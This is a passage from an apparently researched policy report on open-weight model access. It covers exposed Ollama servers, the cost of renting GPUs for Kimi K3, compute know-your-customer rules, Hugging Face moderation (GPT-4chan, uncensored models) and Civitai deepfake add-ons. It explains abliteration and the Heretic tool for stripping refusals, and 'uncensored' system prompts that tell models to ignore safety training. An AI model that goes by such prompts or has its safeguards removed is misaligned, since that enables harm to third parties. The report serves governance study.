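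About 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, and 22% could process images. SentinelLABS considers tool access the most serious risk, because a stranger might get a model to read private files or run code on the owner's system. But the scan only read each server's description of its abilities, and another program must carry out the model's tool calls. Many of these servers may have had no such program connected, so the 48% is best read as an upper limit on the share of hosts with working tools.

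At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, had a standard "uncensored" system prompt, which tells the model to ignore its safety training. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because the researchers could see only the prompts that servers revealed. The figure also leaves out uncensored models with altered weights, since they don't need such a prompt.

#### Free use without an account

A stranger can find an open server through a search engine such as Shodan, list its models and start sending prompts. Cisco found that 89% of the endpoints it discovered accepted requests in OpenAI's format, so a script written for one would work on most others. The server's owner pays for the hardware and electricity. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 capable hosts that were online 87% of the time on average, which is enough to produce spam or phishing messages in bulk.

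The stranger needs no account or payment card and never agrees to any terms. Ollama does not receive the prompts. The owner might find the stranger's internet address in the server's logs, but the stranger can disguise it, and many owners probably never look. Someone who received a phishing email written this way could not trace it to the server, let alone to the person who sent the request. SentinelLABS adds that attackers could pass other traffic through home computers so that it seemed to come from an ordinary household. This would only work if the server made outgoing connections on a stranger's behalf, and the scan did not test for that.

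The scans found servers that strangers could use but did not identify who was using them, so they can't show how many were used without the owner's permission or how many owners had opened them on purpose. Most of the models were also small enough for a stranger to run on a laptop. The main advantage of using an open server is therefore that a stranger can generate more output for free and be somewhat harder to trace if they commit a crime, rather than gain any new ability.

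Closing these servers takes a long time. A cloud company can shut down a customer's machine, but security teams have no such authority over a computer in someone's home. They may not even know whom to contact. SentinelLABS could not determine the network type of 16 to 19% of the hosts, depending on the classification method.

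## Running the largest open-weight models on rented GPUs

The largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer, so someone who wants to run one without an inference host has to buy or rent data-centre hardware. A renter has almost as much control over the model as a home user does, but the rental company takes a payment and can switch the machine off.

### How much memory the models need

A model with one trillion parameters, such as Mistral's Large 4, takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so a machine with eight of them has 640 GB. That leaves 140 GB for the cache and other working memory. At 8 bits the weights would take up 1,000 GB and would not fit on that machine.

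In practice, a 4-bit model fits more tightly because some parts are kept at higher precision. At an average of 4.5 bits, the weights would take about 563 GB and leave less than 10 GB per GPU. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a recipe for a one-trillion-parameter Moonshot model at 4 bits, instead lists eight 141 GB H200 GPUs. Vast.ai's *Kimi K2 Instruct 0905*, a template from a large GPU marketplace, also recommends eight H200s for an older model of the same size.

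Kimi K3 is almost three times as large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is the same size, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, so anyone who can run it has a model close to the best closed ones, at least for agentic coding.

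K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1,400 GB if they were all stored at 4 bits. Its files come to 1,561 GB because only some of the weights are at 4 bits, according to a guide to the model by the GPU rental company Runpod. The 4-bit weights belong to K3's experts, small networks that specialise during training. K3 selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, so only about 104 billion parameters take part in each step. This saves a great deal of computation but no memory, since any of the other experts may be needed for the next token.

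| Machine | Total memory | One trillion parameters at 4 bits (500 GB) | One trillion at 8 bits (1,000 GB) | Kimi K3 (1,561 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 GB | Fits, 140 GB left | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | Fits, 628 GB left | Fits, 128 GB left | Does not fit |
| 8 B200s | 1,440 GB | Fits, 940 GB left | Fits, 440 GB left | Does not fit |
| 8 B300s | 2,304 GB | Fits, 1,804 GB left | Fits, 1,304 GB left | Fits, 743 GB left |

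K3 fits in a single machine only if the machine uses B300s, the newest of these chips. Even on that setup, Runpod limits conversations to 128,000 tokens, although the model can handle about a million. Unsloth has compressed K3 to 594 GB, which would barely fit on eight H100s. That is less than 2 bits per parameter, so the compressed version probably makes noticeably more mistakes than Moonshot's.

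On older chips, K3 has to run across several machines. Twenty H100s have enough memory to hold the weights, but the GPU rental company Hyperstack used 32 in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). The company's method gives every GPU an equal slice of each layer, so the number of GPUs must divide evenly into both 96 and 7,168, two dimensions of the model. The largest number that does so is 32, and the next one down, 16, leaves too little memory. K3 was answering questions eleven minutes after Hyperstack started the software. The log shows room for only 140,352 tokens in the cache, although Hyperstack says the full million-token context was available.

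### What the hardware costs

Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed the B300 at $10.49 an hour on 2 December 2026. At that price, eight B300s, enough to run K3, cost $83.92 an hour, or $2,014 a day. The table compares this with other companies' prices and with the price of eight H100s, the minimum for a one-trillion-parameter model.

| Company | Date of price | 8 H100s per hour | 8 H100s per day | 8 B300s per hour | 8 B300s per day |
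|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Undated | $15.36 | $369 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Runpod | 2 December 2026 | $35.12 | $843 | $83.92 | $2,014 |
| CoreWeave | 20 July 2026 | $49.28 | $1,183 | On request | On request |
| AWS | 9 October 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | $142.40 | $3,418 |

The Vast.ai figure is a lowest price from CostBench's *All Vast.ai Plans & Pricing*. The CoreWeave figure comes from a comparison in Vast.ai's *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026), and the AWS figure comes from Thunder Compute, another GPU rental company. Vast.ai and Thunder Compute have a reason to choose unflattering prices for their competitors, but anyone can check these list prices.

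Prices rose in the second half of 2026, so the dates of these prices matter. Runpod charged $7.39 an hour for a B300 on 20 July, $8.99 on 9 October and $10.49 on 2 December, a 42% increase in less than five months. CoreWeave may therefore charge more now than it did in July. AIMultiple, which tracks prices across many clouds, puts the November median at $9.32 for a B300 and $3.92 for an H100, so Runpod is somewhat more expensive than average.

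People who accept less reliability can rent cheaper hardware. Hyperstack paid $64 an hour for its 32 H100s by using spot machines, which the cloud provider can take back when it needs them. Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA H100 SXM GPUs from $4.39/hr* lists H100s at $2.69 an hour each on the company's cheaper tier, Community Cloud. Eight would cost $21.52 an hour, if one owner had eight in the same machine.

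A short session costs less than a full day's rental because Runpod bills by the second. Runpod estimates that downloading and starting K3 takes about an hour, so an hour of setup and an hour of use would cost $168, plus a little for storage. Few individuals would spend that on casual chat, but it is a small sum for a criminal group or a company. Serving many people is much more expensive. Moonshot recommends at least 64 GPUs for a production service, and 64 B300s in a Runpod cluster would cost about $16,600 a day.

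### When renting is cheaper than paying per token

An inference host charges for the tokens a customer uses, while a GPU rental company charges for the time, whether or not the model is doing anything. Renting becomes cheaper when

tokens per day > daily rent ÷ the host's price per token

The number of tokens eight GPUs can process limits the savings. In *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, measured K3 on a coding workload with many users at once. Each GPU processed 6,083 tokens a second, counting input and output, while each user received 50 tokens a second. At that speed, eight GPUs would process about 175 million tokens an hour. At Runpod's December price, this costs 48 cents per million tokens when the machine is fully loaded, and more at any lower load.

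| Host's average price per million tokens | Tokens per day at which renting costs the same | Share of the eight GPUs' capacity |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 4.0 billion | 96% |
| $1 | 2.0 billion | 48% |
| $3 | 671 million | 16% |
| $10 | 201 million | 5% |

The prices in the left-hand column are illustrative. Hosts usually charge more for output than for input, so the average price depends on the customer's mix of the two.

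One person comes nowhere near these volumes. At 50 tokens a second, one person would receive 4.3 million output tokens in 24 hours, at a cost of about $466 per million. Runpod also sells K3 by the token, through an endpoint it manages, and puts the price at cents per prompt. If a prompt cost five cents, a renter would need to send about 1,700 an hour to break even. Runpod recommends the endpoint for most customers with steady, moderate traffic, even though it would earn more by renting them a machine that sat idle.

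Hosts also have the advantage of cheaper hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* explains that the firm converts speeds to costs with its own model of cloud prices. That model assumes $2.26 to $3.00 an hour for the B300, which brings the cost of K3 down to 10–14 cents per million tokens. Runpod's price is at least three and a half times as high. A host with hardware that cheap could profitably charge 40 cents and still undercut a fully loaded Runpod machine.

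The calculation also assumes that the renter can get the same speed as SemiAnalysis. Lambda, a GPU cloud company, ran K3 on 16 B200s in two connected machines and processed a total of 1,492 tokens a second across 32 simultaneous requests. At Runpod's cluster prices, that would cost about $29 per million tokens, about 60 times the SemiAnalysis figure. Lambda's older chips explain part of the difference. Lambda also used random text, whereas coding agents repeatedly send much of the same text, which lets a server reuse its earlier work.

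Cost alone therefore gives most people a reason to use a host. Renting makes sense for organisations with very heavy traffic and for anyone who values control enough to pay for it. Control can mean keeping medical records away from a host, retraining the model for a specialised task, or removing its refusals. Runpod lists fine-tuning as available on a rented machine but not on its K3 endpoint.

### The skills that remain necessary

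Ready-made templates have removed much of the setup work. A template packages the inference software with suitable settings, so the renter picks a model and a machine instead of installing everything by hand. Vast.ai's *August 2026 Product Update* announced templates for K3 within weeks of the model's release. On Runpod, the renter can load vLLM's prepared package for K3 as the machine's starting software.

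Running K3 is still harder than using Ollama. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) rates the model "hard" to deploy. Runpod warns that a download can fill the wrong disk and fail with a misleading error, and that the server may print nothing for several minutes while it loads. Someone who mistakes this silence for a crash and restarts the server pays for the loading time again. A patient person with some experience of Linux servers can solve these problems, and Runpod's guide gives the solutions.

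Using several machines is harder. A Hugging Face user reported running K3 on 16 H200s, a setup for which most official instructions offered little help. vLLM used so much memory for the weights that almost none remained for conversations, even with twice as many GPUs. Another program, SGLang, worked after the user fixed a network setting and stopped the 16 processes from overwriting each other's temporary files. The finished system produced only 17 tokens a second for one request and 147 across 54 requests. This user clearly knew how to run a computing cluster, and a beginner would probably have given up or paid for many idle hours.

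Finding the hardware can be another obstacle. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster to trying to buy drugs. *GPU.net*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, reviews a marketplace that advertises 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers. The reviewers tried to book the faster type of H100 or H200, but every attempt failed. They eventually got two smaller machines, one of which lacked the drivers needed to use its GPUs.

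A renter without these skills can hire someone who has them or choose a smaller model. The trillion-parameter models that fit on eight H200s need only one machine, which avoids the network problems. The same skills apply to every open-weight model of this size, so someone who has run one can run the next more easily.

### What a marketplace knows about its customers

Some of the companies ask for little before renting out a machine. Runpod's B300s are self-serve, and it requires a contract only from customers who want reserved capacity, a fixed rate or other business services. Vast.ai customers can start with $5 of credit and don't have to speak to a salesperson. At least one smaller marketplace accepts bitcoin and stablecoins, so it doesn't get a name from a payment card when customers pay that way. CoreWeave, by contrast, asked customers to contact its sales staff about B300s. In a sales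 conversation, the company learns who wants the machines and perhaps why, though this isn't a security check.

A marketplace that forbids illegal use has few ways to detect it, since it ordinarily sees rental hours and traffic volume but not prompts. It might infer that someone is running K3 from a 1.56-terabyte download followed by weeks of small requests, but it couldn't tell whether that person was writing a novel or committing fraud.

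Prompts may still pass through someone else's equipment. By default, requests to a model on Runpod go through both Cloudflare, an internet company, and Runpod's own web proxy. Customers can connect directly instead, but Runpod warns that this traffic is unencrypted unless they encrypt it themselves. These arrangements make it technically possible for intermediaries to read prompts. That does not show that any do so, and routine reading would drive away customers who rent for privacy.

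#### The owners of the machines

Vast.ai runs a marketplace where GPU owners set their own rental prices, and it owns few or none of the GPUs itself. Sacra, an investment research firm, counts more than 17,000 GPUs from 350 owners, an average of about 49 each. Spheron, a competitor, reports in *Vast.ai Pricing 2026* (2026) that an H100 might cost 90 cents an hour from an unverified owner, while data centres that Vast.ai has verified charge $1.50 to $2.27.

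This verification protects renters, who have to trust a stranger with the hardware and the data they put on it. Renters don't have to give the owner equivalent assurances about themselves. The marketplace handles the renter's account and payment, so the owner may know only that someone is paying for the machine.

If a renter uses someone else's machine to send phishing emails or attack a network, the victim sees the machine owner's internet address and complains to the owner or the internet provider. The owner can disconnect the machine at once, but needs the marketplace to identify the renter or close the account. The renter can then move to another owner's machine, and can stay on the same marketplace if the account remains open. An owner who inspected renters' files to prevent this would invade the privacy of legitimate customers and might break the marketplace's rules.

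Small owners matter less for the largest models than for small ones. A single gaming card can run Gemma, and a hobbyist may have one to rent out. A machine with eight B300s is data-centre equipment, so its owner is usually a business with contracts and a reputation to protect. Rules aimed at these businesses would cover most machines that can run K3, but not hobbyists' gaming cards.

### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

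Several proposals would require GPU providers to find out more about their customers, but most focus on those who train powerful models. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) argued that the US government should require cloud companies to identify customers who buy enough computing power to develop a frontier model. Providers would also keep records and report high-risk customers. The rules would apply only above a threshold that officials could adjust over time. Egan and Heim pointed out that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a government can't easily recall a chip after its sale.

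Heim and colleagues (2024) extended the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* by giving compute providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules. They argued that providers can often distinguish training from inference, and estimate the amount of computation, without reading the customer's data. This would help a regulator find an undeclared training run, but it is less useful against misuse of a finished model, because harmful and harmless inference put much the same load on the GPUs.

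In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including their name, address, means of payment and IP addresses. It would also have required reports when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The department had not made the rule final by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that the reporting requirement was based on. He left in place the January 2021 order that the identity checks are based on.

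The identity checks had no minimum amount of computing power, so a foreign customer who rented eight GPUs to run K3 would have had to provide identification. An American would not, and neither would a customer of a foreign company that didn't resell American services. The training reports would not have applied to any of these customers, because running a finished model is not training.

Thresholds based on total computation would not cover this customer even if they counted inference. The revoked order set its main reporting threshold for models at 10^26 operations. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured, eight B300s would perform about 10^16 operations a second and take more than 300 years to reach the threshold.

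#### Rules on Chinese use of chips

American export rules depend instead on whether the computing power is for a Chinese company. In guidance from 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) requires a licence for chips intended for companies whose headquarters, or whose parent company's headquarters, are in China or certain other countries. A private person who rents GPUs in London or Texas doesn't meet that description.

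Some newer measures address remote use directly. A BIS rule from 15 January 2026 allows case-by-case approval for exports of chips such as the H200 to China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include know-your-customer checks and safeguards on remote access. They apply to buyers of the exported chips, so a customer of an American or European marketplace would not encounter them. The US House of Representatives also voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* describes as an attempt to close the cloud rental loophole in the controls on China.

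The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further, requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Someone renting eight GPUs for private use is not a Chinese company and uses only a tiny part of a large data centre. But operators can't know whether they need a licence without knowing who their large customers are, so the rule may lead some of them to check identities more carefully in general.

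#### A threshold for inference

A rule aimed at people who run the largest models could count the GPU memory a customer rents at one time. A threshold of 600 GB would cover eight H100s and anything larger. Customers would find it fairly hard to evade by splitting the order between companies, because GPUs that run a model together exchange data for every token and need fast connections. The size of a long training project is easier to hide, because the project can be divided into separate jobs.

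A rule requiring identity checks for GPU rental would mostly identify people with ordinary reasons for renting, such as researchers, start-ups and companies with confidential data. It would add little burden for the many who already give a name and a payment card, but it would not reveal what they do with the model. It would mainly help police link a machine to a person after a crime, and deter people who don't want to be traced. A determined criminal could use a stolen identity, a front company or a marketplace in a country without the rule.

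The threshold would also have to fall as compression improves. Unsloth's smallest copy of K3 is already down to 594 GB. Gemma needs only a single card, which costs 89 cents an hour on Runpod. Lowering the threshold to cover that card would mean checking the identity of nearly every student and hobbyist who rents a GPU, while people with a gaming computer at home could run the same model unchecked.

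## Hugging Face: moderating a model hub

People who run a model at home or on rented GPUs usually download it from a hub. A hub can therefore act before a local runner or rental marketplace is involved, but it has to judge the model without seeing how people use their copies. Hugging Face, the largest hub, faced this problem publicly in June 2022 over the model GPT-4chan.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube audience, took GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, a 4chan board where many users express racist and antisemitic views. The model learned to imitate the posts. According to Andrey Kurenkov's 2022 essay in The Gradient, an online AI magazine, Kilcher then used the model to run bots that posed as people on the same board and wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days. Kilcher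 released a video about the experiment on 3 June. Kilcher also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, with a warning that the model was very likely to produce hate speech, and published code for running the model on a server, but not the code for the bots.

Hugging Face first left the weights up but switched off the inference widget, which let visitors try the model on its page without downloading anything. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, explained the decision in KCramer's thread *Decision to Post*, on the same page. He called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but thought researchers could use the model to study parts of the web that were already in other models' training data. It had also beaten GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

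Critics replied that the widget was less dangerous than the downloadable weights, since it gave one answer at a time while anyone with the weights could produce thousands automatically. By 7 June Hugging Face had rushed out a gate that made users request access before downloading, according to Delangue's announcement, which Fortune (2022) reproduces. The company then blocked all downloads, as Delangue confirmed in a Motherboard article that the AI Incident Database preserves. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Hugging Face kept the block because it could find no licence or gate that would restrict others to research use.

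Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher who led the criticism, argued that no ethics board would have approved exposing teenagers on 4chan to generated abuse without their knowledge. Oakden-Rayner proposed treating such models like sensitive medical data, with applicants describing their research and signing an agreement. Kilcher asked for one concrete harm that someone could not also cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. Kilcher added that the bots could not handle the logins most websites require, and that even 4chan had blocked them.

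Kilcher was right to compare GPT-4chan with what was already available, but the comparison favors the model less than Kilcher suggested. Kurenkov pointed out that GPT-4chan let a programmer with no AI experience generate abuse without having to train a model. The scientific case for open release was also weak. On the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, all three models did worse than random guessing, so GPT-4chan may have scored higher only because the extra training made it forget some common misconceptions. Researchers who wanted the model could have emailed Kilcher for it.

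People had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face blocked downloads. When a user complained in the thread about not being able to get past the gate, another posted a link to a copy of the weights on the Internet Archive. The *GPT-4chan* page in the documentation for text-generation-webui, a program for running models locally, stated that Hugging Face had shut the model down and listed two other ways to get it. At 16 bits, the weights take up about 12 GB, which fits on a gaming graphics card. Blocking the download ended Hugging Face's part in supplying the model and probably kept casual visitors from trying it, but anyone who searched for a copy could still find one.

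### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Moderators have to run a model to find out what it does, whereas they can judge a post by reading it. One participant in the GPT-4chan thread tried the online demo four times with ordinary tweets, got offensive or conspiratorial replies three times, and guessed from this that about 20,000 of the bots' 30,000 posts were toxic. Four attempts are far too few to support that estimate. A reliable estimate requires suitable hardware, many prompts and someone to judge the answers, and a moderator would have to repeat the work for each new model. Switching off the widget made such checks harder for outsiders, who then had to download the model to test it.

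The same model can have harmful and legitimate uses. Kurenkov lists four research projects that trained or used models to generate hate speech so that software could learn to detect it. None of them released a model trained to generate hate speech, which suggests that the research did not depend on open distribution. GPT-4chan was fairly easy to judge, because Kilcher had trained it to imitate one abusive forum. A general-purpose model without refusals is harder to judge, because it can help write ransomware, a crime novel or a test of a company's defences, and Hugging Face doesn't know which of these a downloader has in mind.

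The harm also happens away from the hub that hosts the model. GPT-4chan's bots posted on 4chan, while Hugging Face could see only how often people downloaded the model, so it could not have settled Kilcher's challenge about concrete harm from its own records. Of the two sites, only 4chan could block the bots, but it had no control over the weights hosted on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face later wrote in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that it assesses a model or dataset by considering where it came from, how its developers have handled it and how people have used it. The company knew all of this about GPT-4chan because Kilcher had published a video explaining it. But when a new account uploads a model with a two-line description, a moderator may know little about the model's origin and nothing about its use.

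### Reports, removals and the written policy

In June 2023 Hugging Face adopted a new content policy with consent as a core value, covering what users see and how models represent real people. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it preferred to let users and uploaders settle disputes and would intervene only when necessary.

The current version of Hugging Face's policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas last captured it in October 2026. It bans all sexual material involving minors, non-consensual sexual content, other people's private information and anything illegal. It also covers content meant to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malware. Hugging Face may remove or disable an upload and suspend the account behind it, and it promises immediate action on clear violations. The policy also lets the company moderate other material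 case by case as machine learning develops, but sets no criteria for those decisions. An uploader can contest a removal by email or take it to a certified dispute settlement body.

Hugging Face now requires users, before uploading anything, to take steps to reduce the risk that others will use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. eSafety (2025), Australia's online safety regulator, announced the change after raising concerns with the company. The requirement moves some of the testing to the uploader, who knows most about the model, though an uploader who intends harm is unlikely to test it honestly.

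Anyone can report a model from a menu on its page, giving an ethical, legal or other reason. The report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. This lets outsiders see the company's reasoning, as they could with GPT-4chan, and lets the uploader respond. But a person whose face was used in a sexual image model may not want to complain in public, and a report can prompt others to download the model while it is still available.

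Hugging Face publishes the legal takedown notices it receives. One copy of its log lists 15 between June 2022 and July 2024. Most senders were companies or rights holders' groups, including Meta, Stability AI, the New York Times and the Pokémon Company. The log covers only legal demands, so it does not show how many reports users file about dangerous models or how many of those lead to a removal.

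Three of the 15 notices came from so-vits-svc, a project whose software people use to imitate voices. At least two of them concerned voice models of Xi Jinping. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that a Hugging Face co-founder removed one such model because the voice software's terms banned political uses and Hugging Face's terms banned impersonation without consent. Similar models of Joe Biden remained on the site. Political favouritism could explain the difference, but Hugging Face could also be acting mostly on complaints, and so-vits-svc had complained about the Xi models. Either way, whether a model stays up seems to depend partly on whether anyone objects to it.

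### Gates and warning labels

Hugging Face built its gate in a hurry for GPT-4chan, and it is now an ordinary option for uploaders. A gate's strength depends on who approves the requests. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of how easily software can remove refusals from recent models, put five of its modified models behind a gate with automatic approval. Users receive the weights once they log in and share their contact details with the author. According to the paper, this records who obtains the weights but doesn't limit who can. The record might later help an investigator if the contact details are real.

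The study used the gate only for versions of OLMo-2-32B, the only original model for which the study's author had found no public copy without refusals. It withheld its versions of Gemma-2-27B. It released the rest openly, on the grounds that comparable models were already available. That reasoning is sensible for any single release, but if every uploader follows it, the first copy on the hub becomes the justification for all later ones, including better ones.

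With manual approval, an uploader could refuse requests, but would have to judge strangers' stated plans, and anyone approved could pass the files on. Hugging Face rejected any gate for GPT-4chan because of these limits.

The "Not-For-All-Audiences" label is a weaker measure that warns visitors but leaves the model available. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin et al., 2025) found it on 1,916 of 11,598 uncensored models, or 16.5%, and treats it as a sign that a model breaks the content policy. But the labelled models were still on the hub, so the label is better evidence that someone thought them unsuitable for general viewing than that Hugging Face had found a violation.

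### Uncensored models

Most new uncensored models come from abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. This required some knowledge of how language models work internally until late 2025, when a free program called Heretic reduced it to one command. 10a Labs, whose survey of uncensored models began in January 2024, found that uploaders added about 89 original uncensored models a month before Heretic and about 338 a month afterwards. Heretic accounted for slightly more than half of new originals in November 2025 and in early 2026. That leaves roughly 150 a month from other methods, up from about 89, so Heretic does not explain the whole increase.

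Hugging Face's treatment of these models appears to depend heavily on how uploaders describe them. In October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose page advertised it for offensive cyber operations. It left up other models from the same uploader, Audnai, that were described only as unrestricted or abliterated, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). One of these, another version of GLM-5.3, supposedly refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. A different account offered a GLM-5.3 variant and claimed that the model had produced keyloggers and ransomware in tests.

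The policy's ban on hacking content depends on intent, and the easiest evidence of intent to find is the description on a model's page. An uploader can therefore avoid attention by deleting a sentence from that description without changing the weights. Testing the model would be harder to evade. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed complied with every harmful request in its tests, so whether a model is labeled "for offensive operations" or "abliterated" may matter very little to someone who wants to attack a network.

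Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, accepts that such models help defenders look for vulnerabilities but considers free distribution an obvious risk. Catherine Flick, who studies technology ethics, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the loss of control once a model is released. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish abliteration, wants a middle course that lets people customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards. They disagree mainly about who downloads the models, which Hugging Face's public download counts do not show.

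Stokel-Walker (2026) argues in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that whether Hugging Face follows its own policy has become a more pressing question since Nvidia bought the company.

Removing a model does the most good when the model is hard to recreate. The GPT-4chan project took Kilcher about three months, but someone who loses access to a small abliterated model can make another with Heretic. Doing the same with the largest models requires data-centre hardware. If no one had copied the modified GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed, its removal may therefore have inconvenienced more people than removing an 8-billion-parameter model would.

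10a Labs found that three accounts made 52% of the quantised copies of uncensored models. One of them, mradermacher, made 36% and takes requests from the public. Acting against a few accounts could affect far more files than pursuing more than 1,000 original producers, but it could also remove many harmless models. RichardErkhov, another of the three accounts, has published more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of them were in the survey.

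The third account, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. The account had made 936 copies, 11% of the total. 10a Labs reports that copies persist elsewhere but does not say how many of the 936 had an equivalent there, or whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well banning a major copier would work.

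### How many uncensored models are on the hub

Four counts give quite different totals. The one by Sokhansanj (2025) appears here as 10a Labs summarises it.

| Count | Period | How it found the models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | New models tracked up to March 2025 | Software that inferred which models were uncensored from a map of their relationships and a small set of known examples | 11,598 |
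| Sokhansanj | Published September 2025 | Hugging Face repositories | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 55 search terms and the full output of 15 prolific accounts | 3,471 originals and 8,164 quantised copies |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | The tags "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | More than 6,500 |

The totals do not form a trend because they were counted in different ways. A search for tags misses models described in other terms, and a count that includes quantised copies can be several times larger than a count of originals. The uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found made up less than 2% of the more than 700,000 language models they searched. These models averaged 15,461 downloads each, but a few very popular ones probably raise that average a good deal, since StarChat-β alone had 2.6 million.

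10a Labs' search for uncensored models returned 17,727 candidates, which OpenAI's GPT-5 classified in a single pass. GPT-5 rejected 30.3% as irrelevant and kept 12,360, including some merged models and malicious datasets. The 30.3% measures how imprecise the search was, not how often GPT-5 was wrong. No person checked a sample of the classifications, so the study has no estimate of what share of the counted items belong in the count (precision) or what share of all uncensored models the search found (recall). If one in ten of the kept items was a mistake, the total would be too high by more than 1,200.

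Even a correct count of uncensored models includes some that don't answer everything. The uncensored models Sokhansanj tested complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

Testing models that are openly advertised as having their safeguards removed seems feasible. 10a Labs recorded a peak of 1,077 uploads in a month, about 35 a day, and many were copies of one another. A company could run a standard set of harmful prompts on each original and check a sample of the copies. Finding models whose uploaders hid the change would take much more work, because Hugging Face would have to test ordinary uploads too.

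### When the hub also runs the model

Hugging Face has more control over how people use a model when it runs the model than when it only stores the files. While GPT-4chan's widget was on, visitors prompted the model through Hugging Face's site, so the company could stop that use at once without deleting the file. It could not stop people who had downloaded the weights from using them.

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small web applications that its users build and publish. A visitor can use a model in a Space without installing it or knowing how to run it. Hugging Face's content policy applies to Spaces, but the company expects each Space's creator to enforce it there. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff moderator, no-mad, told the owner of one Space that the provider of a service is responsible for keeping it within the law and the site's rules, even if the provider doesn't control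 how people use it. The moderator asked for guardrails and suggested not storing every picture the application produced.

An investigation by the European watchdog AI Forensics suggests that many makers of image tools do not add such guardrails. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven of the nine leading tools it tested on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and that only 3% of tools had any moderation. The 3% must come from a larger group than the nine. Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, applies the finding to the majority of Hugging Face's models, which is much too broad for a test of nine popular image tools on a site most people use for other things. 404 Media found that users have also re-uploaded more than 5,000 image models of real people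 that Civitai, another hub, had banned.

When Hugging Face routes a request to a partner host, both companies' rules apply. A partner can decline to serve an uncensored model that Hugging Face stores, in which case a user has to download it or find another host. If Hugging Face deletes a model's page, a partner that already has the weights can keep selling access through its own service. Hugging Face can stop sending customers to that partner, but only the partner can remove the model from its service.

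## Civitai: image models and sexual deepfakes

The 5,000 models of real people that users moved to Hugging Face came from Civitai, which opened in November 2022 as a hub for image models. Besides hosting models, Civitai let users pay each other to make new ones and sold image generation on the site. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024.

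### How Civitai made deepfakes easier

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image, video or recording of an identifiable person. Many models on Civitai build on open image models such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux. These base models can't reliably draw a particular person unless photographs of that person were common in the training data.

Users fill that gap with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of further training. Each layer of a base model contains large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves a grid as it is and trains two much narrower ones, which the software multiplies together and adds to the original:

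adapted grid = original grid + (narrow grid A × narrow grid B)

A LoRA is a small add-on file that works with any copy of the same base model. It is small because it stores pairs of narrow grids of numbers instead of full-size grids. A 4,096-by-4,096 grid holds 16.8 million numbers, while two 4,096-by-16 grids hold 131,072 in total, or 0.8% as many. A hub that stores only the LoRA can spread a person's likeness, because the base models are easy to get elsewhere.

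Each of Civitai's main features saved the user a different part of the work.

| Feature | What the user got | What the user no longer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | Finished add-ons, searchable by name and tag | Photographs of the person, or any training |
| Paid requests | An add-on or image made to order | The skill to make one, or luck in finding one |
| On-site generator | Images in a web browser | A suitable graphics card and software |

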